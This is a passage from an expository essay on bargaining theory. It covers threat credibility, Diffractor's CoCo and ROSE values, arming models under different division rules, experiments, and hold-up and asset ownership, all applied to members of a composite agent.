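For some time, game theorists built this guarantee into the definition of the games they studied. At a 1994 seminar on Nash's work, John Harsanyi described cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) instead treated how people manage to commit themselves as a central problem. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*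 (2009), Schelling's criticism helped turn Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten towards games without built-in commitment.

Selten later developed a test, subgame perfection, which requires every planned action to be in the actor's interest when the time comes to take it. Sabotage fails this test because both partners would rather work than sabotage once the firm has broken up. If they can't commit themselves in advance and the break-up happens only once, the threats aren't credible and the division returns to 5 and 5.

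Diffractor makes a similar objection to the CoCo value. The other side chooses its threat only because it knows you will give in, and if negotiations sometimes failed, it would wish it had committed to something else.

The partners still have an incentive to threaten each other if their talks occasionally break down, but not if they break down often. Suppose the talks fail with probability *p* whatever the partners do, and the second partner has committed to sabotage. The first partner expects 5.5(1 − *p*) if she also commits to sabotage and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* if she plans to work, so committing to sabotage is better for her as long as *p* is below 1/5.

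Diffractor also traces the problem to one of the five conditions from which Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value. The condition is that giving a player another strategy never lowers that player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because knowing all the options lets the pair achieve the largest total.

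The condition lets threats affect the division. If a player's only action were the one it would use as a threat, a sensible opponent would accept the CoCo division to avoid the consequences. By the condition, giving the player back its other actions can't make it worse off, so it must still get at least its CoCo value. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so each gets exactly its CoCo value. Diffractor objects to the step where the player gets its other actions back. You might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise be forced to hurt you, but it doesn't follow that you would pay someone who could choose not to hurt you.

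An extra option can hurt the player who gains it, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves, but once you get one, your opponent can demand that you sometimes swerve too.

One reader of Diffractor's post is not fully convinced, because some decision theories tell an agent to choose its whole policy in advance, including what it will do in situations that the policy itself makes unlikely. Such an agent could decide to drive straight on if bargaining breaks down, with or without a steering wheel, because having that policy gets it a better deal. Its threat isn't necessarily empty just because carrying it out would harm the agent.

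Whether the threats are empty therefore depends on what the members are like. Business partners can sometimes commit themselves by signing contracts or staking their reputations. It is less clear how one of a person's conflicting wishes could commit itself to anything.

### Falling back only on sincere actions

As a remedy, Diffractor proposes measuring gains from a disagreement point that both sides would stick to. Each side's fallback action has to be its best response to the other's, judged only by what happens if the talks fail. The two sides then maximize the total and split the surplus equally. In the partners' example, this gives (3, 3) and an equal division. A side would gain nothing from a new way of hurting the other if it would never want to use it.

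Diffractor suggests using a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the members can base their actions on a shared signal, such as a coin toss, and neither can gain by deviating alone. This is a natural choice if the members can already coordinate their actions when they agree. It is also much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, in which the members choose without a shared signal.

There are usually many correlated equilibria, so the members would still have to bargain over which one to use as their fallback. Suppose that two members with 10 to divide would play Chicken if they failed to agree, and that driving straight on while the other swerves is worth 3 more than being the one who swerves. It is sincere for the first member to drive on while the second swerves, and equally sincere for them to do the reverse. The first fallback leads to a division of 6.5 and 3.5, the second to 3.5 and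 6.5, and a weighted coin toss between them can produce any division in between. Diffractor also finds no clear way to extend the proposal to larger groups, because what a group can get on its own depends on whether the others cooperate with one another. Diffractor presents the proposal as a possible way forward and considers the problem still open.

The same reader also objects that sincere fallbacks give members an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. A member who comes to want the outcome it would otherwise have threatened no longer has to bluff.

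Suppose the first partner develops a taste for revenge, so that she values sabotaging the other at 2 more than the money it would make her. If the second partner works after a break-up, she now gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from working, so she would sincerely choose sabotage. He would still work. The disagreement point is therefore (4, 0), and the partners divide the 10 into 7 and 3. She gains 2, of which 1.5 comes from the harm he now expects from a break-up and 0.5 from her own higher break-up payoff. She receives this gain in money, without sabotaging him, because the partners don't break up.

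The reader doesn't find this argument very strong because, as far as they know, the threat-based rule doesn't reward honesty about preferences either. In the example, the same taste for revenge would raise her share under Nash's threats from 5.5 to 6.5, a gain of 1 instead of the 2 she gains under sincere fallbacks. Sincere fallbacks therefore make an existing problem worse in this example.

This kind of leverage requires a way to change what one wants, or to hand the decision to someone who wants something else. For example, a partner could let a vengeful relative make her decisions if the couple breaks up. A wish cannot hand decisions to someone else, but a person who dwells on a grievance may develop a stronger wish to act on it, whether or not anyone planned this.

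Another suggestion from the comments is to base the disagreement point on what really happens when bargaining fails. This would exclude bluffs and fallbacks that exist only on paper. But members who avoid a conflict don't learn how it would have ended, so the suggestion is to assume that bargaining sometimes fails and use what the members observe when it does.

### Threats during a long disagreement

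The objection about credibility is strongest when bargaining can break down only once, because carrying out the threat then achieves nothing. Members of a composite agent often keep affecting each other while they disagree, like spouses who share a home or business partners who share an office. Abreu and Pearce argue that Nash's threats make much more sense in this setting.

In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two players choose an action and make a demand in every period, and the actions determine what both receive in the meantime. Either player can accept the other's demand at any moment, and an enforceable contract then governs everything that follows. Many divisions are possible in equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, such as never accepting less than a certain amount. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn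 one, so both sides may hold out, hoping the other will give in first. One stubborn type demands the share that Nash's threat game would give it and carries out its Nash threat while it waits. By imitating this type, a player can secure almost exactly that share when stubborn players are rare.

The partners' example helps explain why. The payoffs in the table are now what the partners receive in each period without a deal. The first partner demands 5.5, which leaves 4.5 for the second, and the second demands 5, which leaves 5 for the first. Each partner loses some amount per period by waiting instead of accepting the other's offer, and would get some extra amount if the other gave in. In the model, the partner with the higher ratio of this loss to this gain is under more pressure and almost certainly gives in at the start.

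If both work while they wait, her ratio is (5 − 3)/0.5 = 4 and his is (4.5 − 3)/0.5 = 3, so she gives in. If she sabotages him while they wait, her ratio rises to 6 but his rises to 9, so he gives in instead. If he sabotages her in return, her ratio is 10 and his is 11, so he still gives in.

Sabotage makes holding out worse for him and stops as soon as they agree, so it doesn't require her to take revenge after everything is lost. Abreu and Pearce advise choosing an action that hurts the opponent without hurting oneself too much, which is also what makes a good threat in Nash's game. The guilt in the example of Bob the vegan works somewhat similarly, since it keeps bothering him until he makes amends to the preference that lost.

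Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, reach Nash's solution in a different way. They formalize a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to select among the equilibria of the two-stage game, and apply similar reasoning to an infinitely repeated game with contracts. They, too, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in the repeated game than in Nash's original setting.

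Both models still rely on enforceable contracts. Abreu and Pearce note that without them, a small chance of stubborn players is not enough to single out one division, because nobody can guarantee the other side a particular share of the future. This seems to conflict with the fourth link in the argument about power-seeking, that the members can't agree to stop looking for leverage. The two are compatible if the members can write a binding deal about how to divide what they produce, but not about how each prepares for the negotiation. A law firm, for example, can easily put profit shares in a contract, but would find it much harder to stop a partner from quietly collecting material for a lawsuit.

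## How much is spent on leverage under different division rules

Building leverage usually takes time or other resources, and the group loses whatever its members spend on it, even if they reach an agreement and never use the leverage. For example, a law partner who spends her evenings preparing a lawsuit against her colleague can't spend them serving clients. How much members spend on leverage depends partly on how much a better fallback increases their share under the division rule.

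Economists study this with a two-stage model. Members first decide how much of their resources to put into production and how much into "guns", meaning anything that would help in a fight, including lawyers. This choice is *non-contractible*, which means the members can't bind each other to a particular amount. They then divide what is left, knowing that they will fight if they fail to agree. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, points out that spending on guns changes both the disagreement point and the set of possible agreements, whereas in Nash's game of threats only the disagreement point could change.

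### A worked case

Suppose two members have 100 units each and spend $g_1$ and $g_2$ on guns. The rest forms a common pool, $X = 200 - g_1 - g_2$. In a fight, member 1 wins the whole pool with probability $p = g_1/(g_1+g_2)$, which is its share of all the guns. The fight itself destroys part of the pool and leaves a fraction *t* of it. The disagreement payoffs are therefore $tpX$ and $t(1-p)X$. If the members split the surplus equally, member 1 gets

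$$V_1 = \frac{X}{2} + \frac{tX(2p-1)}{2}$$

The first term is half the pool, and the second is what member 1 gains by being better armed. Another gun raises *p* but takes a unit out of the pool. At member 1's best choice the two effects balance:

$$tX\,\frac{g_2}{(g_1+g_2)^2} = tp + \frac{1-t}{2}$$

The left side is the gain from a better chance of winning, and the right side is member 1's part of the lost unit. Since the members are in the same position, both buy the same amount *g*. Then *p* is 1/2, the right side is 1/2, and the left side is $t(100-g)/2g$. Solving for *g* gives

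$$g = \frac{100\,t}{1+t}$$

| Fraction of the pool that a fight leaves (*t*) | Guns per member | What each member ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

When a fight would destroy nothing, the members spend half of their resources on guns. They then divide the rest equally, although they could have divided the full amount equally without buying guns.

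Members arm less when a fight would be more destructive, because guns are useful here only for what members could win with them in a fight, and *t* scales that prize. Each gun takes half a unit of the pool from each member whatever the value of *t*. If a fight would leave nothing, members gain nothing by arming. So if the model is right, members who could break up cleanly have more reason to arm against each other than members whose break-up would ruin them all.

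Each member bears only half the loss from its own spending on guns, and the other member bears the rest. Members spend more in larger groups. Suppose *n* members have 100 units each, split the surplus equally if they agree, and fight all against all for the whole pool if they don't. The same calculation then gives $g = 100\,t(n-1)/(1+t(n-1))$. With *t* = 0.5, each of ten members spends about 82 of its 100 units.

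The amount spent also depends on how closely the division follows the fallbacks in practice. If the two members expect the division to respond half as much as predicted, as it did in Anbarci and Feltovich's first experiment, *t*/2 replaces *t* in the formula, and spending at *t* = 1 falls from 50 to 33. A rule that gives less weight to fallbacks should therefore leave both members better off.

### Three rules compared

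*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines whether this is true of well-known division rules. In the model, two members dispute some land. Each also has labor and some land the other can't take. A member can turn labor into guns or combine it with land to produce butter. Extra land adds less butter the more land a member already has. Each additional gun raises a member's chance of winning by less than the one before, and equally armed members have equal chances.

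A fight in this model destroys nothing, and the winner takes all the disputed land. The members still prefer to settle because land has diminishing returns, so a guaranteed half produces more than an even chance of getting all or none would produce on average.

The comparison uses each member's *ideal payoff* as well as its disagreement payoff. The ideal payoff is the most that a member could get while leaving the other just willing to settle. The three rules are:

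- *Split the surplus* is another name for the egalitarian rule, which gives both members the same gain.
- *Equal sacrifice* makes both members fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule moves both members the same fraction of the way from their disagreement payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

If members can transfer payoffs without loss, all three rules and Nash's give the same result. A member's ideal payoff is then the total minus the other's disagreement payoff, so equal sacrifices imply equal gains. Two law partners dividing money therefore can't reduce their spending on leverage by switching between these rules. The choice of rule matters when one member's loss doesn't equal the other's gain, as when an extra acre is worth more to whoever has less land.

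The proof compares the rules when the two members are identical. Under every rule, each member then gets half the disputed land and gives up the same amount of butter to make a gun. The rules can differ only in how much land one extra gun would bring.

Under split the surplus, a gun affects the division directly because it raises its owner's disagreement payoff and lowers the other member's. Under equal sacrifice, it affects the division only by changing the ideal payoffs. Suppose a gun raises member 1's disagreement payoff by one unit of butter. Member 2's ideal settlement must now leave member 1 a little more land. Member 1 has little land in that settlement, so an acre might be worth two units of butter to it, and half an acre is enough. Member 2 has plenty of land, so an acre might be worth only one unit to it, and giving up half an acre lowers its ideal payoff by half a unit. The gun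 therefore has about half the effect it has under split the surplus. The effect under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a weighted average of the other two.

Spending on guns is thus highest under split the surplus, lower under Kalai-Smorodinsky and lowest under equal sacrifice. Since each member gets half the land in every case, their payoffs rank in the opposite order, and both prefer equal sacrifice. They could not both prefer the same rule if the disagreement point and the possible agreements were fixed, because a change of rule that helped one member would then hurt the other.

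The proof doesn't extend to members who differ, because their differences affect both the division and each member's reasons to arm. Anbarci and colleagues studied such cases numerically. Sometimes no rule was best for both members, but only when they were very different. Neither split the surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both. The proof leaves out Nash's rule because it was hard to compare analytically with the others. In simulations it behaved more like Kalai-Smorodinsky than like either of the other two.

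They conclude that norms against making threats can do some good even when all parties are armed. When diplomats call threats inappropriate, they may help maintain a convention that gives threats less weight and so makes weapons less worth buying.

The model assumes that the members will follow the equal sacrifice rule when they divide the surplus. But a member that has bought more guns than the other would do better under the split-the-surplus rule, so it has a reason to reject equal sacrifice at that point. If both members expect this, equal sacrifice won't reduce their spending.

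### When members need each other

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) includes Nash's rule and adds gains from trade. Two countries with equal resources each choose how much to spend on guns, and the rest goes into a common pool, as in the worked case. If they fight, the winner takes the pool and the countries don't trade. If they settle, each uses its share of the pool to make a different good, and they trade.

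The gains from trade depend on *σ*, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. When *σ* is low, the goods are poor substitutes and the gains are large. At *σ* = 2, a country does as well with trade and half the pool as it does with the whole pool and no trade. Below 2, it prefers trade and half the pool.

With 100 units per country, the model gives the following spending on guns:

| Division rule | Smaller gains from trade (*σ* = 3) | Larger gains from trade (*σ* = 2) |
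|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 41 | 33 or 0 |
| Nash | 37 | 20 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 0 |

Countries that expected a war would spend 50 each. The 33 is the same as in the worked case with *t* = 0.5, because at *σ* = 2 a war that ends trade leaves the countries with half of what they could have had together.

Under equal sacrifice, neither country arms when *σ* is 2 or less. The gains from trade are then so large that a country free to choose any division wouldn't take everything, because it wants the other country to produce goods for it to buy. Its ideal division already leaves the other country at least as much as that country would expect from a war, so more guns wouldn't change either country's ideal payoff.

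The split-the-surplus rule has two equilibria when *σ* is between 1.5 and 2, one in which both countries are armed and one in which neither is. If neither is armed, a country could guarantee victory and take most of the pool by acquiring a single gun, but it prefers half the pool and a productive trading partner. The unarmed equilibrium disappears again when *σ* falls below 1.5. The rule then leaves an unarmed country a large enough share to remain a useful partner, so the other country can profit by arming.

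Nash's rule always leads to some arming. Its solution lies where one country can gain only at the other's expense, and a country that improves its disagreement payoff by arming always moves the solution in its own favor. Both countries are still better off than in the armed equilibrium under split-the-surplus, though worse off than in the unarmed one. So if the members of a composite agent bargain by Nash's rule, a strong need for one another reduces their spending on leverage but doesn't remove the reason for it.

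In this model the countries never fight, because they divide the pool only once and settling is always better. They might fight if they had to bargain again later and couldn't commit to future divisions, since under an armed peace they pay for arms every year, whereas victory might remove the need to arm. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) studies this kind of problem in a setting where only war is destructive but the two sides arm even when they settle.

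### A rule designed to resist threats

Diffractor, who criticized the CoCo value for rewarding new ways to hurt people, later proposed replacing it with the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). In the simplest version, two players can pay each other, and a coin toss decides which one leads. The leader commits to an action. The follower would otherwise choose the response that is best for itself, so the leader pays it just enough to choose the one with the highest combined payoff. This determines how much the leader can extract. The follower then proposes the best plan overall, guarantees the leader that amount and keeps the rest. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

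The two hot-dog vendors again make $3 and $1 per customer and choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. If the first vendor leads, she goes to the beach. The second would make $100 there and $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If he leads, he goes to the beach, where she would join him and make $300. At the airport she would make $240 and he would make $200, so he could pay her $60 to go there and keep $140. She then proposes the best plan, with her at the beach and him at the airport, which leaves him his $140 and gives her the other $540.

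On average she gets $560 and he gets $120. The CoCo value gave him $240 because it counted the full harm he does to her by selling at the beach.

Now suppose he finds a way to cost her $1,000 wherever she sells, at no cost to himself. This would gain him $500 under the CoCo value but nothing under ROSE. If he used it while leading, the combined total and the payoff she could get by ignoring his offer would both fall by $1,000, so the amount he could extract would stay the same.

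To achieve this, ROSE drops the condition that an extra action never lowers a player's value. Diffractor blamed this condition for the trouble with the CoCo value. It still holds for a leader, who can ignore an unwanted action, but an extra action can lower a follower's value, as it does for the driver in Chicken who gets a steering wheel.

Diffractor acknowledges that ROSE doesn't stop every kind of threat. Suppose the second vendor can damage the first vendor's stall at the beach but not at the airport. If he leads and threatens to do this, she prefers to go to the airport without being paid. He can then extract $200 instead of $140, and his average rises from $120 to $150. Any damage above $60 has the same effect, so he would pay up to $30 for the ability to damage her stall but has no reason to look for more harmful ways to do it.

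To extend ROSE to larger groups, Diffractor first tried the usual method, which treats every possible coalition as a single player facing everyone else. In one example, a member of a shared house will blow it up unless someone pays a dollar. The method gave this member less than they could get by blowing up the house, so they would have refused the deal. The final version puts the members in a random order, and the earlier ones extract what they can from the later ones. Diffractor has a proof that ROSE is the only rule with certain desirable properties when one player can only pay the other. A similar proof covers two players who can both act, but it needs less obvious conditions, and Diffractor is not entirely satisfied with it. Diffractor is also unsure whether ROSE is the right rule in general.

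When payments between players aren't possible, a bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over this choice using the same rule, and expects each round to leave less to disagree about. A reader objected that one obstinate player could threaten to ruin everything at that stage too.

Another reader gives the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away. Under ROSE the customer owes him one cent, because throwing the loaf away is worth nothing to him, even though the ingredients cost a dollar. The reader notes that the baker could phone the customer before baking and ask her to commit to paying $1.01, but this becomes complicated if she doesn't yet know whether she will want bread. If she has an even chance of wanting it, she would have to promise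 to pay $2.02 in case she does.

The baker's problem matters for composite agents because their members make useful investments as well as hostile ones. A rule that stops members from gaining by preparing to hurt each other may also stop a member from recouping an investment that benefits them all.

Whether ROSE would reduce the spending in the worked case depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If each of them keeps half the pool, guns matter only once a member would rather fight than keep its half. With *t* at 0.5 or less, no member would prefer to fight, so nobody needs to arm. But if any failure to agree leads to a fight, ROSE splits the surplus over the fighting payoffs as before, and the members spend as much as they did under the ordinary rule.

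### Experiments on arming

For *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) ran an experiment with pairs of students at Rutgers University. Each student divided five units between "defense" and a joint pot, to which the experimenters added one unit. The students then made demands on the pot. If the demands were too high and neither student gave way, a random draw awarded the whole pot to one of them. In the basic version, a student's chance of winning the draw equaled their share of the pair's defense spending.

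This is close to the worked case with *t* = 1, which would give 2.75 units of defense each. Students had to choose whole numbers, so the prediction was 3. They spent 3.33 on average, which was not significantly different from the prediction. This means they put about two thirds of their resources into defense, which produced nothing.

Other predictions were less accurate. If defense spending comes out of a common pool, who started with more shouldn't affect how much each side spends, as long as nobody runs out. When one student had seven units and the other had three, both were still predicted to spend 3, but the richer students spent 4.38 and the poorer ones 2.12. Clarke and Sopher also tried a version in which defense spending had a stronger effect on the chance of winning. Students with five units should have raised their spending to 4, but they spent 3.28. They don't seem to have adjusted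 much to what an extra unit would bring them. Students also avoided conflict in 40% of the rounds, although the theory predicted that they would always fight. Clarke and Sopher could not tell whether this was due to generosity or a dislike of risk.

Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, tested whether the destructiveness of a fight affects how much people arm. Students in pairs each bought up to five units of arms at 10 per unit, then chose whether to share a prize of 100 in proportion to their arms or fight for all of it. The game lasted a random number of rounds, four on average. Students who shared paid for their arms in every round, while those who fought paid only once. A fight destroyed a fixed 10 of the prize in some sessions and 10 for each unit of arms in others.

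| Damage from a fight | Predicted arms | Average arms bought | Students chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Grows with arms | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |

Students bought fewer arms when fights were more destructive, as in the worked case, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. The reason was also somewhat different. The students shared in proportion to their arms, not according to what they would get in a fight, so destruction reduced arms purchases by making fights less attractive.

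Tripling the price of arms to 30 increased both spending and fighting in Smith and colleagues' experiment when damage grew with arms. Students bought only 1.99 units on average, but their spending on arms in a round roughly doubled, from about 30 to about 60, and the share of decisions to fight rose from 37.5% to 55%. A higher price makes a long armed peace more expensive, and fewer arms make a fight less destructive. Making leverage more expensive could therefore leave the members of a group worse off.

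The worked case assumes that members always reach an agreement, so the guns are the only cost. Leverage can also make agreement less likely. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had 288 participants in Munich bargain over a prize. They gave one person more strength by making effort in a fight cheaper for that person than for the other. Participants could not buy strength in advance, and they chose how much effort to make only if talks failed.

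When both people in a pair made their own demands, talks failed 26.9% of the time if the two were almost equally strong and 53.2% if one was much stronger. When the experimenters proposed a division that reflected the difference in strength, the failure rates were 33.6% and 35.9%, which are not significantly different. Unequal strength seems to cause the most failures when the parties have to work out for themselves what share it entitles them to. An equal split is an obvious choice for two people of similar strength, but in the very unequal pairs the stronger person could expect more than half the prize from fighting.

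## When the search for leverage turns outward

Members who buy guns with money from a common pool make their group poorer, but they take nothing from the rest of the world. The same is true of a law partner who diverts the firm's fees to a private account or spends her evenings preparing a lawsuit against a colleague. The composite agent expands only if a member looks for leverage outside it and brings in something the group didn't have.

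A member may gain more leverage by competing with a partner inside the firm than by looking outside it. Suppose that winning a client's personal loyalty takes time and effort she values at 10, and that the client would be worth 20 to her if the firm broke up. If the client is new to the firm, her fallback rises by 20. With equal bargaining weights, this raises her share by 10, which only offsets her effort, so she gains nothing unless the client also brings the firm some income. If the client already uses the firm and would otherwise have followed the other partner, his fallback also drops by 20. Her share then rises by 20, for a net gain of 10.

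Members have good reason to fight over what the group already has. They turn outward when that becomes harder, because the clients inside have settled loyalties or the other partner defends his own clients, or when outsiders are much easier to win over. More is also usually available outside the group.

### What an outside resource is worth, and to whom

Let an outside resource cost the member who acquires it *c*. It adds *v* to the joint total under an agreement and *k* to the acquirer's disagreement payoff. The resource is *portable* if its holder keeps it and can use it alone after a break-up, and *k* measures what that is worth. Under an equal split of the surplus, the acquirer gains

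$$\frac{v+k}{2} - c$$

and the other member gains (*v* − *k*)/2. The two gains add up to *v* − *c*, which is what the group as a whole gains.

Suppose the firm has almost as much work as it can handle, so a new client would add only 4 to its income. But if the partner who brought in the client had to practice alone, the client would still be worth 20 to her. With *v* = 4, *k* = 20 and *c* = 10, she gains 2 by courting the client and the other partner loses 8.

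The partners could also spend their evenings promoting the firm's name, which neither of them could use after a break-up. If this adds 16 to the firm's income at the same cost, then *v* = 16, *k* = 0 and *c* = 10. The table compares each partner's gain in the two cases, with the first partner's gain listed first.

| Who makes the effort | Courting a loyal client | Promoting the firm's name |
|---|---|---|
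| Neither partner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first | 2, −8 | −2, 8 |
| Both | −6, −6 | 6, 6 |

If the other partner courts a client, the first loses 8 by doing nothing and 6 by courting one too. If he doesn't, she gains 2 by courting one. Each partner therefore does better by courting a client, whatever the other does. They end up dividing the firm's income as before, but they have spent 20 on two clients who bring in 8. The firm has expanded, although both partners would have preferred that it hadn't.

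Promoting the firm's name has the opposite problem. Each partner would gain 6 if both did it, but a partner who does it spends 10 and gets back only 8 from it, so neither does.

A single owner would acquire any resource for which *v* is greater than *c*. A member of the firm acquires it if the average of *v* and *k* is greater than *c*. Members therefore acquire too much when a resource is worth more to one of them after a break-up than to the group while it lasts, and too little when it is worth less. Rivalry shifts acquisition toward portable resources, but it can raise or lower the total. If the firm's only opportunities were like promoting its name, the partners would expand the firm less than a single owner would.

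Much therefore depends on how often *k* exceeds *v*. When returns diminish, something can easily be worth more to one partner than to the whole firm. Suppose a law practice earns ten times the square root of its number of clients. A firm with 100 clients earns 100, and another client would add about 0.5. A partner who could take only nine clients with her would earn 30 alone, and a tenth would add about 1.6, which is three times as much. Assets that duplicate what the firm already has create a similar gap. If one partner is on good terms with the local judges, the firm gains little if the other is too, but he would need those contacts if he were on his own.

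### Which members look outside, and how far they go

Members with little bargaining weight gain the most from a better fallback, so they have the strongest reason to acquire portable resources. A member with weight *w* gains *wv* + (1 − *w*)*k* − *c* by doing so. In the example, a partner with a weight of 1/5 would gain 6.8 by courting the client, while a partner with a weight of 4/5 would lose 2.8.

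The tilt is stronger in larger groups. In a group of ten equals where any refusal ends all cooperation, a member who courts the client gains 8.4 and the other nine lose 1.6 each. If all ten do it, each loses 6, as in the group of two. Promoting the common name becomes very unlikely, because no member would pay 10 for it unless it were worth more than 100 to the group.

These figures apply when the acquirer pays the whole cost. If the first partner can charge the dinners to the firm, and doing so doesn't reduce what she could earn alone, she pays only half. Her gain from courting the client then rises from 2 to 7, and the other partner's loss rises from 8 to 13.

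The incentive can also disappear easily. Suppose the partners expect shares to respond to fallbacks only half as much as predicted, as in Anbarci and Feltovich's first experiment. The client's effect on the first partner's fallback is then worth 5 to her instead of 10, and she would lose 3 by courting the client.

The incentive has a limit, even when it is strong. Each acquisition changes the surplus by *v* − *k*, so a resource acquired only for leverage always shrinks the surplus. Suppose the partners earn 100 together and could each earn 20 alone. The surplus is 60, and each loyal client reduces it by 16, so three such clients leave a surplus of 12. If the first partner has courted two of them and the second has courted one, the second gets 46 of the firm's income. Courting another would raise his fallback to 60, and he would gain 4 after paying the cost. But the firm would then break up,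 because the partners could earn 120 separately and only 116 together. A race for portable resources can't go on indefinitely within one composite agent, because it uses up the surplus that gives the members a reason to stay together. After a breakup, the former members' actions no longer result from bargaining inside the group.

### Hold-up and ownership

Economists call the problem with promoting the firm's name *hold-up*. A member pays for something that benefits the group, and once the cost is sunk, the others take part of the benefit through bargaining. Grossman and Hart (1986) used this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* to explain why some firms merge and others stay separate.

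In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers of two firms first make investments that they can't specify in a contract, then decide how to use the firms' assets. They can't settle that use in advance either, because too many things might turn out to matter, but they can negotiate once they know which ones do. If they don't reach a deal, the owner of each asset decides how to use it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. What each manager would get under the owners' decisions is the disagreement point, and the managers split equally whatever a deal adds to it.

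Each manager therefore gives equal weight to what an investment would earn under the deal (*v*) and what it would earn without one (*k*), even though they always make a deal. A manager keeps investing until the average of the two equals the cost of one more unit.

In one of Grossman and Hart's examples, a power plant sits next to a coal mine. After the plant installs its boiler, the boiler may turn out to work badly with high-ash coal. If the plant owns the mine, the plant's manager can order the miners to dig where the coal is cleanest, though an agreement that took the mine's costs into account might involve less clean coal. If a better boiler is worth more with cleaner coal, the plant's manager invests too much in it, because half of the return that counts for the decision comes from coal the plant won't burn. The mine's manager invests too little. If the firms stay separate and failing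 to reach a deal would hurt both, both managers invest a moderate amount, which is still too little.

Ownership thus affects how much *k* a given investment creates. Hart and Moore (1988) explain this in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* by asking whom each side can dismiss. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the other workers and the assets, while someone who only buys the firm's services must keep or dismiss the firm as a whole. If a law partner owned the office and the files, she could carry on without her colleague, so money she spent on the office would add to her own fallback. If he owned them, her spending would add to his fallback instead.

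People can take some resources with them no matter who owns the firm. Grossman and Hart mention a client who buys the one-lawyer firm that serves him. Owning the firm may not help him make the lawyer do him a special service, because she still controls her own work.

Insurance provides some evidence. In some companies the agent who sells a policy owns the client list and can move those clients to another insurer, while in others the company owns the list. To reward agents for finding clients who will renew and keeping them satisfied, companies pay part of the commission only when a client renews. But if the company owns the list, it can raise its prices or cut its service in a region, and agents there lose renewals they have worked for. Owning the list protects agents from this, but it also weakens the company's reason to advertise or train agents, because they can take the resulting clients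 elsewhere.

Grossman and Hart therefore predicted that agents would own the client list where renewal depends most on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short, but only about 12% in life insurance, where clients rarely switch. The two kinds of insurance differ in other ways, and Grossman and Hart say they interpret their model with considerable latitude here. Still, the pattern suggests that businesses sometimes make a resource portable on purpose, because a member who can keep it has more reason to go out and find it.

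### When leaving ends the negotiation

So far *k* has counted as part of the disagreement payoff. If a member can use the resource only by leaving for good, the outside option principle applies instead, which changes who has a reason to invest.

*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) illustrates the difference with a chef and a skipper who run luxury cruises on a yacht, an example that goes back to Hart and Moore. The skipper can spend 11 researching a better route, which raises the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. If he owns the yacht, he could earn 50 without the chef, or 60 if he has done the research. If the chef owns it, she could earn 50 without him, and his research would be useless to him. Whoever doesn't own the yacht could earn 20 elsewhere.

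| Who owns the yacht | Skipper's gain if the alternatives are disagreement payoffs | Skipper's gain if they are outside options |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 15 | 10 |
| Chef | 10 | 20 |

In the first column, each gain is the average of *v* = 20 and *k*, which is 10 if the skipper owns the yacht and 0 if he doesn't. He does the research only if he owns the yacht, because only then does he gain more than the 11 it costs. In the second column, he does it only if the chef owns the yacht. Her outside option of 50 is then at least half of the revenue with or without the research, so she gets exactly 50 and he keeps the rest, including all 20 that the research adds. If he owns the yacht, he gets only his own outside option, which the research raises from 50 to 60.

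*Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership* (Chiu, 1998) also finds that losing an asset can strengthen the loser's reason to invest. *Does asset ownership always motivate managers* (de Meza and Lockwood, 1998) shows that the original conclusions hold if managers can pursue other work while they negotiate. If taking the best alternative job ends the bargaining, it is sometimes better if a manager with an important investment to make does not own the assets.

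The reversal depends on the skipper's investment being worthless to the chef if he leaves. Suppose he also modifies the yacht's keel so that it can reach more ports. The whole investment costs 16, and after a break-up the new keel would be worth 10 to whoever owns the yacht. If the chef owns it, her outside option rises to 60, so the skipper gains only 10 and doesn't invest. If he owns it, his outside option rises from 50 to 70, and he invests. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* gives other examples of investments that stay with the asset's owner when the investor leaves, such as a scientist's discovery when the company owns the patent.

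Members should therefore avoid bringing in resources that a rival would keep. If a resource adds *j* to the other member's disagreement payoff, the acquirer's gain falls to (*v* + *k* − *j*)/2 − *c*.

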